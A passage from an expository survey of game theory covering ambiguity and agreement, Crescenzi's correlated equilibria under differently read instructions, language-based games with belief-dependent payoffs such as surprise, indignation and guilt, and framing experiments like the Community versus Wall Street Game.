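| 30° | yes | no |
| 5° | no | yes |
| 17° | no | no |

Ann reads both "Ann felt an extreme temperature" and "Bob felt an extreme temperature" as the event {0°, 30°}, while Bob reads both as {0°, 5°}. On either reading, the two sentences are true in the same states, so under innermost scope it is common belief that Ann felt an extreme temperature exactly when Bob did. At 0° each of them also believes that both felt one. But Ann considers 30° possible, and at 30° Bob would not believe that anybody had felt an extreme temperature. She therefore gives only probability 1/2 to Bob's believing that both did, so common belief in this fails at the second step. At 0° they also give the same event different probabilities, since Ann is certain of {0°, 30°} and Bob gives it probability 1/2.

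Halpern and Kets call a signal public if it is common belief that everyone received it. When players are aware of the ambiguity, a public signal leads them to give every event the same probability, because each gives probability 1 to the other's cell and so both have updated on the same set. Conversely, if two such players both received a signal and give every event the same probability, the signal was public. They can still disagree about formulas. After the cook's remark about 4 or 5 spots, the diners give every event the same probability but disagree completely about "the apron is dirty".

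For unaware players, the result is roughly the reverse. Suppose a car is burgundy in state a and scarlet in state b, and the two states are equally likely. Player 1 uses the two words interchangeably, but player 2 does not. In state a, a host tells both players that the car is burgundy, and each thinks it is common belief that both have received this information. Both are then certain of the sentence "the car is burgundy", but player 2 concludes that the state is a, while player 1 still thinks state a has a probability of only 1/2.

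The 2012 paper states that unaware players give the same probability to every formula after a public signal. This is too strong if it compares player 1's probability for the event she takes a formula to mean with player 2's probability for the event he takes it to mean. In the one-state example, a public signal would teach the players nothing, so p would still have probability 1 for one player and 0 for the other. The reasoning does support a weaker claim, that each player, interpreting every formula in her own way, thinks that the two of them give it the same probability.

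| After a public signal | Same probability for every event? | Same probability for every formula? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared interpretation | Yes | Yes |
| Unaware of ambiguity (outermost scope) | Not always | Each player thinks so |
| Aware of ambiguity (innermost scope) | Yes | Not always |

Public signals are a demanding requirement for another reason. If players are even slightly unsure when a message arrives, its content never becomes common knowledge as game theorists traditionally define it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition that avoids this problem and uses it to rederive the agreement theorem.

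### Whether different priors already explain it

Since economists could already explain disagreement by giving players different priors, a sceptic might regard ambiguity as the same explanation in other terms. In one direction the sceptic is right. Halpern and Kets show how to turn any structure with ambiguity into one without it, in which the same formulas are true under innermost scope:

1. Make one copy of every state for each player.
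2. In player j's copy of a state, give each basic statement the truth value that j gave it in the original.
3. Let each player's new cells contain every copy of the states in her old cells, so she cannot tell the copies apart.
4. Let each player put all her probability on her own copies.

For the apron this gives twenty states, all with a single interpretation. "The apron is dirty" is true in seven of diner 1's ten copies and five of diner 2's, so the probabilities are still 7/10 and 5/10. However, the diners no longer have a common prior, because each gives probability 0 to every state the other thinks possible. Their new priors agree about every unambiguous statement, such as "the apron has five spots", because it has the same truth value in both copies of a state.

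The translation works for belief but not for knowledge. In an ordinary partition model, if player 2 knows p, then p is true. When p is ambiguous, player 1 can correctly hold that player 2 knows p and that p is false, because player 2 knows p under his own interpretation.

The reverse translation is not always possible. In Halpern and Kets's example, three players read p in the same way. Player 1 sees whether it is true. Players 2 and 3 see nothing, and their priors give p probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. Suppose that some structure with ambiguity and a common prior makes the same formulas true at every state. The common prior must then give player 2's event for p a probability of 2/3 and player 3's a probability of 3/4. These could be two different events, but in the original structure players 2 and 3 are also certain that p is true exactly when player 1 believes it. Under innermost scope, everyone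 reads "player 1 believes p" as the same event E, so player 2's and player 3's events for p both match E except on states with probability 0. The common prior would therefore have to give E a probability of both 2/3 and 3/4, which is impossible.

There is another obstacle here besides a common prior. At every state of the example, p holds exactly when player 1 gives it probability 1. In any structure where the same formulas are true, this equivalence must hold under every player's reading. All players read "player 1 gives p probability 1" the same way, so they must also read p the same way, whatever their priors.

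Ambiguity therefore explains fewer disagreements than different priors do, since a theorist who can choose any priors can fit almost any disagreement. Under ambiguity with a common prior and a public signal, aware players will agree as soon as they replace the disputed word with a count of the spots. Halpern and Kets see this limit as an advantage. They cite the economist Stephen Morris, who argued in 1995 that theorists should appeal to different priors only when they can imagine where the differences come from.

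Halpern and Kets also show how ambiguity can produce different priors. In their example, a car's colour has one of three wavelengths, which we can take to be equally likely. The players draw the boundaries of "burgundy" in different places. Let q be the unambiguous statement "the wavelength is between 399 and 404 nanometres".

| Wavelength | Player 1's word | Player 2's word | q |
|---|---|---|---|
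| 400 | burgundy | rosewood | true |
| 403 | burgundy | burgundy | true |
| 405 | scarlet | burgundy | false |

If each player sees the car at wavelength 403, both see burgundy, but player 1 is certain of q and player 2 assigns it probability 1/2. Neither is sure what the other saw. Halpern and Kets then replace these observations with a public announcement, such as a central bank's statement about the economy. In the car example, a dealer announces whether the car is burgundy, and each player trusts him to speak truthfully by that player's own standard for burgundy. A full description of a state must now include the announcement. Player 1 assigns probability 0 to "the wavelength is 400 and the dealer denies that the car is burgundy", while player 2 assigns it 1/3. The players therefore have a common prior about wavelengths but not about wavelengths and announcements together.

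After the dealer says "burgundy", it is common belief that player 1 gives q probability 1 and player 2 gives it 1/2. A ticket that pays $1 if q is true is worth $1 to player 1 and 50 cents to player 2. If player 2 sells it to player 1 for 75 cents, each expects to gain 25 cents. Any transaction cost, however small, can stop trade between people who overlook different possibilities, but this sale would still go ahead with a fee of up to 25 cents each, because each player knows that the other expects a profit.

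### A separate event for each reader

Halpern and Kets (2014), in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, give another way to remove ambiguity. This method keeps the states, partitions and probabilities unchanged, and replaces each basic statement p with one statement per player. For example, (p, 1) means "p as player 1 understands it". All players interpret these new statements the same way, so the model needs only one interpretation.

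The scope then determines which label to use. Under innermost scope, B₁B₂p, "player 1 believes that player 2 believes p", becomes B₁B₂(p, 2). Under outermost scope, it becomes B₁B₂(p, 1) according to player 1. Under innermost scope, "p is common belief" becomes "it is common belief that player 1 believes (p, 1) and player 2 believes (p, 2)". Translating it as "(p, 1) is common belief" would be wrong, because player 2 would then have to believe p in player 1's sense. Halpern and Kets prove that, with these translations, every formula is true in the same states as before.

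A modeller who works with sets can therefore include ambiguity easily, by using two events, P₁ and P₂, and calculating everybody's beliefs about them without formulas. Halpern suggested that set models could match formulas only by building the syntax into the states, as the copying construction does by recording in each state whose reading applies. If the statements are labelled, the syntax doesn't have to be built into the states.

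But a list of events does not show that P₁ and P₂ are two readings of one sentence. A theorist needs this to explain why two people signed the same contract, or why they responded differently to the same announcement. She can add a table that gives each player's event for each sentence, but that table is itself a set of interpretations. Sets can therefore represent the effects of ambiguity once the modeller has worked out how each player reads the sentence, but the sentence has to come from outside the set model.

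The labels also make it possible to express beliefs that the original language cannot, such as player 1's belief that everyone understands p as she does, or that players 2 and 3 agree with each other about its meaning but not with her. Halpern and Kets still see a use for the unlabelled language, because it describes the situation from the players' point of view. A player who has never noticed an ambiguity would talk about p rather than (p, 2).

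Their framework leaves out some kinds of ambiguity. Each player interprets each sentence in only one way, so no player hesitates between two senses of a word. Players also cannot disagree about what "believes" means, as they would if, for example, only one of them required a proof. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) locates the ambiguity in translation instead. It gives two players separate languages, and some statements in one have no exact equivalent in the other, so a translation can leave a range of possible meanings.

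### Instructions that players read differently

Ambiguity can change what players do if they act on the words they hear. Crescenzi imagines a central banker who announces that interest rates will stay the same if growth is "sustained" and fall otherwise. Two firms hear the speech but take "sustained" to mean different growth rates, and neither knows the other's threshold, so the public speech works like two private messages.

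Private messages can help players in a game. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that, if a mediator draws a combination and tells each player only her own part, no player can expect to do better by choosing another action. In a subjective correlated equilibrium, each player has her own distribution, and her part need only be best according to that distribution.

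Crescenzi replaces the mediator with a public list of instructions of the form "if player i receives signal σ, player i plays a". He uses Halpern and Kets's model with innermost scope and a common prior, and assumes that each player's choices are always best by her own reading. He proves two pairs of results for all finite games:

- If the players share one interpretation, every such list leads to a correlated equilibrium, and some list leads to each correlated equilibrium.
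- If their interpretations can differ, the same is true of subjective correlated equilibria.

To prove that the instructions lead to an equilibrium, he notes that a player's signal determines both her cell and her action. The event that she plays a is therefore a union of her cells. Since a is her best choice in each of those cells, it is also best on average over all of them, and the definition of equilibrium uses this average.

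For the converse with one interpretation, he creates one state for each combination of actions in the equilibrium, gives it that combination's probability, and lets each player learn only her own action. With ambiguity, each state instead contains one combination per player, describing what that player thinks everyone is doing. Player i interprets every sentence about signals and play according to her own combination. The common prior is the product of the players' distributions, so this single prior produces each player's own distribution. The second result therefore allows any expectations about play, however inconsistent with each other, as long as each player's choice is best given her own expectations.

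Crescenzi's two examples allow a comparison of the players' payoffs with and without ambiguity, though he does not make one. In the first game, player 1 chooses a row, and each cell lists her payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability, and each gets an average payoff of 1. Crescenzi's correlated equilibrium gives probability 1/6 to each of the six cells with positive payoffs, for an average of 3/2 each. If player 1 is told to play Top, she knows that the column is Centre or Right with equal probability. She expects 3/2 from Top, 1 from Middle and 1/2 from Bottom, so she obeys. The same reasoning applies to the other instructions.

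Crescenzi has the players receive separate signals here, but ambiguous words for one public fact could have the same effect. Suppose the weather takes six equally likely forms, and each player classifies every form as "mild", "fresh" or "harsh", but the two never use the same word for the same form. Each observes only which of her own words applies, and each knows how the other classifies the forms. The instructions are to play Top and Left if it is mild, Middle and Centre if it is fresh, and Bottom and Right if it is harsh. By following them, the players always reach one of the six good cells. If they used the words in the same way, following the instructions would lead to cells that pay nothing, so neither would follow them. In this game, ambiguity raises both players' average payoff from 1 to 3/2.

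The other example is a game in which the players need to match.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equally likely states, a and b, and two signals. According to player 1, both players receive the first signal in a and the second in b. According to player 2, both receive the first signal in both states. Player 1 is instructed to play U after the first signal and D after the second, and player 2 to play L after the first and R after the second. Player 1 therefore plays U in a and D in b, and thinks player 2 plays L in a and R in b. Player 2 always plays L, and thinks player 1 always plays U. Each expects a payoff of 1 in every state.

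If the payoffs depend on what each player does by her or his own account, then in state b they play D and L and both get 0. Their average payoff is 1/2, but it would have been 1 if they had shared either reading. The model does not determine what really happens in b, because the players read the sentence "player 1 plays D" differently. Player 2 thinks that player 1 is irrational there, because he knows that she expects R and believes that she is playing U. This arrangement could hardly last in practice, because the first time state b occurred, both players would expect 1 and get 0.

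## Payoffs defined on descriptions, from 2013

In the games described so far, payoffs depend on what the players do and on facts such as the value of a share. People also care about what others expect. Someone may feel guilty about letting a friend down, or want a present to be a surprise. In 1989 Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs depend on beliefs as well as actions. They represented a player's beliefs by an endless hierarchy made up of her probabilities for the others' actions, her beliefs about their probabilities, and so on. In their model, the only beliefs that could affect a player's payoff were her own. In *Dynamic psychological games* (2009), Battigalli and Dufwenberg removed this restriction and extended the theory to games with several stages.

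In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) replace these hierarchies with formulas. In their simplest example, Bob wants to propose marriage to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. Alice has no choice to make, and the table gives Bob's payoffs.

| | Bob proposes | Bob does not propose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice believes that he will | 0 | 1 |
| Alice does not believe that he will | 1 | 0 |

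In a psychological game, Bob's payoff would usually vary smoothly with α, the probability Alice assigns to his proposing. For example, his payoff could be 1 − α if he proposes and α if he doesn't. In the table, his payoff depends only on what he does and on whether the formula "Alice believes that Bob proposes" is true, which means α = 1.

### Situations

A language-based game starts with the players and their possible actions, but no payoffs. The basic statements have the form "player i plays s", and further formulas combine these using "not", "and" and Bᵢ, which means "player i believes that". The models resemble the Kripke structures described earlier, with probabilities in place of partitions. Each state specifies every player's action and the probabilities that player assigns to the states. Every player is certain of her own action and beliefs, but may be certain of something false about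 the others.

A situation is the set of all formulas true at some state of some model, like the complete lists in Aumann's canonical model. Each player has a payoff function that assigns a number to every situation. If the same formulas are true at two states, each player's payoff is the same at both, so a player can prefer one state to another only if the language can describe a difference between them.

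The kind of game depends on the language. If formulas can mention only actions, each situation corresponds to one combination of actions, and the game is an ordinary one. Adding Bᵢ lets payoffs also depend on who is certain of what. To reproduce psychological games with smoothly varying payoffs, the language must include a formula "player i gives φ a probability of at least θ" for every number θ from 0 to 1.

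Equivalent formulas are true at the same states, so a situation that contains one contains them all. Language-based games therefore cannot distinguish between equivalent formulas, and they do not model players who are poor at logic. All their effects come from what the language can express. A longer draft of Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass's *Language-based Games* cites the cancer experiment as a reason to base preferences on language. But the framework can represent that experiment only if "90 live" and "10 die" are separate basic statements and some model makes one true and the other false, as in the programs of Blume and colleagues.

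### The prisoner's dilemma with indignant players

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

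Bjorndahl and colleagues suppose that neither player wants to live up to low expectations. If Alice defects and Bob was certain she would, she gets −1 whatever he does. Otherwise she gets the standard payoff.

| Alice's action | What Bob believes | Her payoff if he cooperates | Her payoff if he defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | anything | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | not certain that she defects | 5 | 1 |
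| Defect | certain that she defects | −1 | −1 |

The same rule applies to Bob with the roles reversed. Alice should therefore cooperate if she thinks Bob is certain that she will defect, and defect if she thinks he is not certain.

This reasoning compares Alice's payoff with what she would get if she acted differently and everything else stayed the same. When the language can describe beliefs, "everything else" needs a definition. If Alice defects, her situation contains both "Alice defects" and "Alice believes that she defects". Replacing only the first with "Alice cooperates" would leave her wrong about her own action, which the models do not allow. Bjorndahl and colleagues hold fixed only the formulas in which Alice's action appears, if at all, inside somebody else's beliefs. They prove that these formulas, together with either of her actions, determine exactly one situation. Bob's expectations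 about Alice therefore stay the same while she compares her actions.

The game has no Nash equilibrium, even if players can randomise. In an equilibrium, each player knows the probabilities with which the other acts, and every action that a player takes with positive probability must be best for her. There are two cases:

- Suppose Alice cooperates with positive probability. Bob knows this, so he is not certain that she will defect, and the standard payoffs apply. Defecting then pays her 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0, so cooperating is not best.
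- Suppose Alice always defects. Bob is then certain that she will, so defecting pays her −1. Cooperating would pay her at least 0, so defecting is not best.

The game has no correlated equilibrium either, even though a mediator can coordinate the players in this kind of equilibrium. Alice would cooperate only if she thought Bob might be certain she will defect. But with a common prior, in any state with positive probability where she cooperates, Bob cannot be certain that she will defect. She would therefore always defect, and Bob would be certain of it, but then she would do better to cooperate.

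Players can still respond sensibly to their beliefs. Bjorndahl and colleagues call an action rationalizable if a player can take it at some state where there is common belief that everyone is rational. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) restates a theorem that, for ordinary games, this definition agrees with the one Pearce gave in 1984. Under Pearce's definition, an action is rationalizable if the player can defend it as best against actions that the others could defend in the same way.

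A model with four states proves that both actions are rationalizable for both indignant players. Here c means cooperating and d means defecting, with Alice's action first, so cd is the state where Alice cooperates and Bob defects. The following beliefs work.

| True state | Alice is certain of | Bob is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| cc | cc | dc |
| cd | cc | cd |
| dc | dd | dc |
| dd | dd | cd |

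Each player's action is best given these beliefs:

- When Alice cooperates, she is certain of cc. At cc Bob is certain of dc, so he is certain that she defects. Defecting would pay her −1, and cooperating pays 3.
- When Alice defects, she is certain of dd. At dd Bob is certain of cd, so he expects her to cooperate. Defecting pays her 1, and cooperating would pay 0.
- When Bob cooperates, he is certain of dc. At dc Alice is certain of dd, so she is certain that he defects. Defecting would pay him −1, and cooperating pays 0.
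- When Bob defects, he is certain of cd. At cd Alice is certain of cc, so she expects him to cooperate. Defecting pays him 5, and cooperating would pay 3.

Both players are rational at all four states, so their rationality is common belief at each one. But at every state, exactly one player is certain of the wrong state. At cc, for example, both cooperate, but Bob is certain that Alice is defecting. A Nash equilibrium rules out such mistakes, and without them no pair of strategies in this game is stable.

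### A payoff that jumps at certainty

Equilibrium fails here because Alice's payoff from defecting is not continuous in Bob's belief. She gets at least 1 by defecting if Bob assigns her defection a probability of 99.99%, but −1 if he assigns it 100%. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti's equilibrium analysis depends on their assumption that payoffs vary continuously with beliefs.

We can see the difference by smoothing the payoffs. Suppose Bob believes Alice will defect with probability α, and defecting pays her 1 − α times the standard payoff plus α times −1. If each player defects with probability α, then cooperating pays 3 − 3α and defecting pays 5 − 10α + 4α². These are equal when α is about 0.36, so there is an equilibrium in which each player defects 36% of the time. The smooth version of the surprise proposal also has an equilibrium, in which Bob proposes half the time, but the version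 in the table has none. If Bob always proposes, Alice is certain that he will, so he would rather not. If he sometimes doesn't propose, she is not certain, so he would do better to always propose.

Lowering the threshold would not restore equilibrium either. If Alice counts as expecting a proposal whenever she gives it a probability of at least 90%, Bob prefers not to propose when her probability is at least that high and prefers to propose when it is lower. Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that the problem may be the idea of Nash equilibrium itself, under which each player must judge her choice as if it were common knowledge. A player who wants to be unpredictable cannot satisfy that condition. This explains why the table version has no equilibrium, but not why the smooth version has one, since Bob wants to surprise Alice there too. Equilibrium fails only when Bob wants to surprise Alice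 and his payoff also jumps at a threshold.

A jump in payoffs at certainty does not always rule out an equilibrium. In the trust game that Bjorndahl and colleagues adapt from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Alice has $2. She can split it equally with Bob or hand him all of it, in which case it doubles to $4. Bob then either shares the $4 equally or keeps it. If he keeps it when Alice was certain he would share, guilt reduces his payoff to −1.

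In the only equilibrium in which Alice ever hands over the money, she always hands it over and Bob always shares. This is because she hands it over only if he is likely enough to share, and he shares only if she might be certain that he will. In equilibrium, she can be certain only if he always shares.

A finer language can change this prediction. Suppose guilt grows in steps, so that keeping the money pays Bob 4 − k, where k is the largest whole number for which Alice believes he will share with probability at least k/5. If Bob shares with probability 1/2, then k is 2, and both keeping and sharing pay him 2. Alice expects $1 whether she splits the money or hands it over, so handing it over is part of another equilibrium. The same is true for any probability of sharing that is at least 1/2 but less than 3/5. These extra equilibria disappear if guilt instead grows continuously, so that keeping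 pays 4 − 5θ when Alice believes Bob will share with probability θ. A modeller who uses steps for convenience therefore has to check whether the results depend on them.

### A proposal that nobody can rationalize

Bob's wish to surprise Alice can be more demanding. Say that a player suspects something if she is not certain that it is false. In the "deeply surprising proposal", Bob wants to propose only if all of the following are false:

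- Alice suspects that he will propose.
- Alice suspects that Bob suspects that she suspects it.
- The same continues for every greater number of repetitions.

Alice is on guard if at least one statement on this infinite list is true. Bob's payoff is 1 if he proposes when she is not on guard or doesn't propose when she is, and 0 otherwise. Bjorndahl and colleagues adapted the example from one by Geanakoplos and his co-authors, in which a man wants to give flowers only if the recipient expects them.

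Neither of Bob's actions is rationalizable. To prove this, suppose there is a state where the players commonly believe that they are rational.

1. Suppose Alice is not on guard. Then she is certain that Bob will not propose, and certain that he is rational. A rational Bob who does not propose must think that she may be on guard, since otherwise proposing would pay more. Alice therefore suspects that Bob suspects that some statement on the list is true. But this is itself a later statement on the list, so she is on guard after all, which is a contradiction.
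2. So Alice is on guard, and some statement on the list is true. Following its chain of suspicions leads to a state where Bob proposes and the players still commonly believe that they are rational. A rational Bob who proposes must think that Alice may not be on guard. There is then a state where she is not on guard but rationality is still common belief, and step 1 showed that no such state exists.

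If the list is finite, the proof fails, because the suspicion in step 1 may come after the end of the list. Bjorndahl and colleagues call a game finitely specified if each player's payoff depends on only finitely many formulas, and they prove that every finitely specified game has a rationalizable strategy. This theorem covers the simple proposal and the indignant players.

In the proof, given in the longer draft, Bjorndahl and colleagues construct, for any number k, a state where everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, and so on for k levels. They start with a tree of states in which each player's beliefs lead to states further from the root, and they choose best responses from the outer states inwards. Earlier choices remain best responses as later ones are made, because a player's best response depends only on what happens further out.

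Getting from every finite level to all levels at once requires compactness. The logic of belief is compact, which means that a list of formulas can be true together if every finite part of it can. This is enough to prove the theorem if every situation that makes it impossible for everyone to be rational has a finite part that also makes it impossible. Finitely specified games always meet this condition.

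The deeply surprising proposal does not. Bob is irrational if he is certain that every statement on the list is false and still does not propose. But if we know only that he is certain some finite number of them are false, he may still think a later one is true, which would justify waiting.

### Coarse languages for prices and probabilities

A language can also leave out differences that a player could easily state. Shoppers often treat the step from $299 to $300 as larger than the step from $300 to $301. Bjorndahl and colleagues explain this with basic statements that cover ranges of prices. One range runs from $290 up to but not including $300, and the next from $300 up to but not including $310. Prices of $300 and $301 make the same formulas true, so Alice must be indifferent between them. $299 makes a different statement true, so she can prefer it.

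The ranges may be wider for higher prices. Many people would drive an extra five kilometres to save $50 on a $300 purchase but not on a $20,000 one. If one range runs from $20,000 to $20,500, Alice cannot prefer a car at $20,000 to the same car at $20,050. This fits Weber's law, a psychological finding that people need a larger difference to tell larger quantities apart.

Alice can tell 300 from 301, but Bjorndahl and colleagues answer that she forms her preferences in a coarser language than the one she uses to describe the world. They worry more about where the ranges begin and end. With these ranges, Alice cannot care about the difference between $20,000 and $20,050, but she can care about the difference between $19,950 and $20,000. They suggest that the vocabulary may stay fixed while its meaning depends on the context, as "cheap" means different prices for cars and restaurant meals.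 A teacher keeps the grades A and B but may draw the line between them at a gap in that year's marks. Until a theory predicts the boundaries, however, a modeller can place them wherever they fit the data.

Rounded probabilities may explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer gamble 1a to 1b and gamble 2b to 2a.

| Gamble | True probabilities | Rounded probabilities |
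|---|---|---|
| 1a | $1 million: 1 | $1 million: 1 |
| 1b | $1 million: 0.89; $5 million: 0.1; nothing: 0.01 | $1 million: 0.9; $5 million: 0.1; nothing: 0.025 |
| 2a | nothing: 0.89; $1 million: 0.11 | nothing: 0.9; $1 million: 0.1 |
| 2b | nothing: 0.9; $5 million: 0.1 | nothing: 0.9; $5 million: 0.1 |

No utilities can produce both preferences with the true probabilities, because 2a and 2b are 1a and 1b with a 0.89 chance of $1 million replaced by nothing. Suppose instead that Alice uses a few descriptions such as "likely", "unlikely" and "slight chance", and calculates with the middle of the range of probabilities each one covers. With utilities of 1 for $1 million, 3 for $5 million and −10 for nothing, 1a is worth 1 and 1b 0.95, while 2a is worth −8.9 and 2b −8.7, so she prefers 1a and 2b, as most people do.

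This calculation has a flaw, because the rounded probabilities for 1b add up to 1.025. Adding 10 to all three utilities should not change her choice, but it raises 1a to 11 and 1b to 11.2, so that she prefers 1b. Dividing the probabilities for 1b by 1.025 fixes this. With the original utilities, 1b is then worth about 0.93, and she prefers 1a whatever constant we add.

The same approach can explain why someone buys exactly one lottery ticket. Suppose a $1 ticket has a 0.00005% chance of winning $1 million, so it loses 50 cents on average. If Alice treats every chance up to 0.01% as a "slight chance" of 0.005%, she expects to gain $49 from one ticket. Two tickets cost $2, but she still treats the chance of winning as slight, so she expects to gain $48. A simple mistake about the odds would not explain this, because if one ticket looked like a good bet, two would look even better. The explanation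 assumes that she thinks of both tickets as a single purchase.

### Belief-dependent payoffs with sets

Sets can represent most of these examples. A modeller can divide the possible prices into ranges and make the payoff constant within each. For the indignant players, the modeller can use events. In the four-state model, Alice defects at dc and dd, and Bob is certain at cc and dc that she defects. The penalty applies where the two events overlap, which is at dc. The modeller can state this rule once for all models, just as Bonanno stated his definition of rationality for events.

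The Bayesian game, the usual set-based tool for beliefs in games, must be extended to represent surprise. In a Bayesian game, payoffs depend on the players' actions and on a state of nature, and each player has a type that determines what she believes about the state. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) shows that such games can already represent some payoffs that depend on beliefs. For example, a teacher asks a yes-or-no question of a student who has no idea of the answer. The student's payoff is 5 for a correct guess and −2 for passing. For a wrong guess, it is −5 if her classmate does not know the answer and −15 if he does. Her average payoff from guessing is therefore 0 if he does not know the answer and −5 if he does, so she guesses only when he does not know it.

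However, she cannot aim to surprise her classmate by what she does, because the states of nature do not include her action and his type therefore contains no belief about it. Bjorndahl and colleagues give each type an intended action as well as an actual one. Players have beliefs about intentions, and payoffs can depend on those beliefs. In equilibrium, every player does what she intended. To test for equilibrium, the theorist checks whether any player would gain by departing from her intention while the others' beliefs stay fixed.

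An equilibrium can fail to exist in this model too, even though it uses no formulas. Suppose a player wants to go right if her opponent is certain that she intends to go left, and wants to go left otherwise. If her opponent knows her type, there is no equilibrium, even with randomisation. When she intends to go left for certain, she would rather go right, and when she intends to go right with any positive probability, she would rather go left.

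Bjorndahl and colleagues also prove that their equilibria include those of the 1989 psychological games. If payoffs in a game with intentions depend on beliefs in the same way as in a psychological game, the equilibria of the psychological game are exactly those equilibria of the game with intentions in which all types of each player act alike. A few types are enough for this, because in a psychological equilibrium everyone's strategy is common belief, and no other beliefs matter. A modeller who wants only the equilibria can therefore write the payoffs in terms of the probabilities of actions, without mentioning beliefs, as *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) points out in its work on checking psychological games by computer. This would not be enough to find rationalizable strategies, because players may then have mistaken beliefs.

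Formulas are more useful for stating which payoffs are simple. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) acknowledge that psychological game theory is abstract, relies on infinite hierarchies of beliefs, and gives little guidance on how to model particular motives. With formulas, a modeller can write down the one or two statements that matter to a player.

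The existence theorem also depends on formulas. Requiring payoffs to depend on finitely many events would not guarantee a rationalizable strategy. In the deeply surprising proposal, Bob's payoff depends only on what he does and on the single event that Alice is on guard, but the game has no rationalizable strategy because no finite formula describes that event. A theorist who uses sets could require each relevant event to be built from the players' actions by finitely many uses of complement, intersection and the belief operators. Formulas are built by the same steps, so this requirement would amount to defining formulas.

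### Intentions and different languages

People can also measure gains and losses against the actions they intended. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare what they get with what they expected, and that losses weigh more than gains. Bjorndahl and colleagues reproduce Kőszegi and Rabin's example of a shopper who is certain of the price of a pair of shoes.

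Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her and cost $80. Her payoff is the ordinary value of her choice, plus 1 for each dollar's worth she gains compared with her intention and minus 2 for each dollar's worth she loses. If she intended to buy the shoes, buying them is worth 60 − 80 = −20. Leaving without them saves the $80 she expected to spend but loses shoes worth $60 to her, so it is worth 80 − 120 = −40, and she buys. If she intended not to buy, leaving is worth 0 and buying is worth −20 + 60 − 160 = −120, so she leaves. At any price from $40 to $90, her best choice is whichever one she intended.

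Payoffs can also depend on a player's beliefs about her own future actions, which raises a problem that remains open. In another example, Alice can return a library book today, for a payoff of −1, or wait. Waiting gives her a payoff of 1 if she believes she will return the book tomorrow and −5 otherwise. If she returns it today, a theorist can't tell whether that is her best choice without deciding what she would believe about tomorrow if she waited. The method used for the indignant players holds a player's beliefs about others fixed, but it doesn't determine what she would believe about her own future. Bjorndahl and colleagues say their models don't contain enough information about what would happen if she acted differently to handle such cases.

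Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass later gave complete axioms for a class of logics about whether players are rational, in *Reasoning about rationality* (2017). Bjorndahl and Halpern then used descriptions for actions as well as payoffs, in the do(φ) framework.

In the language-based games described so far, all players share one language. The longer draft proposes giving each player her own language, which can vary from state to state, so that players can be uncertain about how others describe the world. For example, a retailer who charges $2.99 instead of $3 relies on a guess about how shoppers round prices.

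## Experiments that change the wording and keep the game

A theorist can write down payoffs that depend on descriptions, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people have such payoffs. An experimenter can keep a game's actions, information and money the same, change only the words, and see whether people play differently. When they do, there are three main explanations:

- **Valued wording.** A player cares about the description itself, so cooperating in a "Community Game" is worth more to her than the same action in a "Wall Street Game". Language-based games represent this directly.
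- **Changed beliefs.** The words change what she expects the other player to do. An ordinary game, written with sets, can represent this.
- **Missed equivalence.** She does not see that two descriptions come to the same thing. Representing this takes a model of imperfect reasoning, such as one with impossible worlds.

The 1982 cancer experiment rules out changed beliefs, because no other player's choice affects the result, but it cannot separate the other two explanations.

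### One game under two names

Psychologists have renamed games since at least 1974. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that players that year cooperated more in a game called "international negotiations" than in one called "economic bargaining". The best-known experiment is by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004). In their first study, 48 male college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some were told it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher among the Community Game players.

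The second study used 40 Israeli pilot trainees and the names Kommuna Game and Bursa Game ("bursa" means stock exchange). The trainees again cooperated more under the communal name and expected more cooperation from others. Their flight instructors, who only made predictions, expected no difference between the names.

These results are consistent with the name changing the trainees' beliefs about each other, but it might instead have changed what they wanted, and their beliefs might have followed. Trainees who expected cooperation in the first round tended to cooperate in the Kommuna Game but not in the Bursa Game. The same expectation went with different choices, which favours valued wording. With seven rounds to play, however, the two groups may have had different expectations about the later ones. A missed equivalence is unlikely in any experiment of this kind, because both groups read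 the same rules and payoffs and have nothing to translate.

*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2012) uses one-round games designed to separate preferences from beliefs. The argument starts with players who are willing to cooperate if the other does. Take the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose Alice dislikes exploiting a cooperator so much that the 5 is worth only 2 to her. If she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability x, then cooperating is worth 3x to her and defecting is worth 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, so she cooperates when x is above 1/2. If a new name for the game raises x from 0.4 to 0.6, she switches from defecting to cooperating even though her preferences are the same.

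When Bob moves first, Alice sees what he did before she chooses. If he cooperated, she gets 3 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she cooperates. If he defected, she gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects. She doesn't have to guess his move, so the name should not affect her if it works through her beliefs about what he will do. It should still make a difference if she valued cooperating in something called a community.

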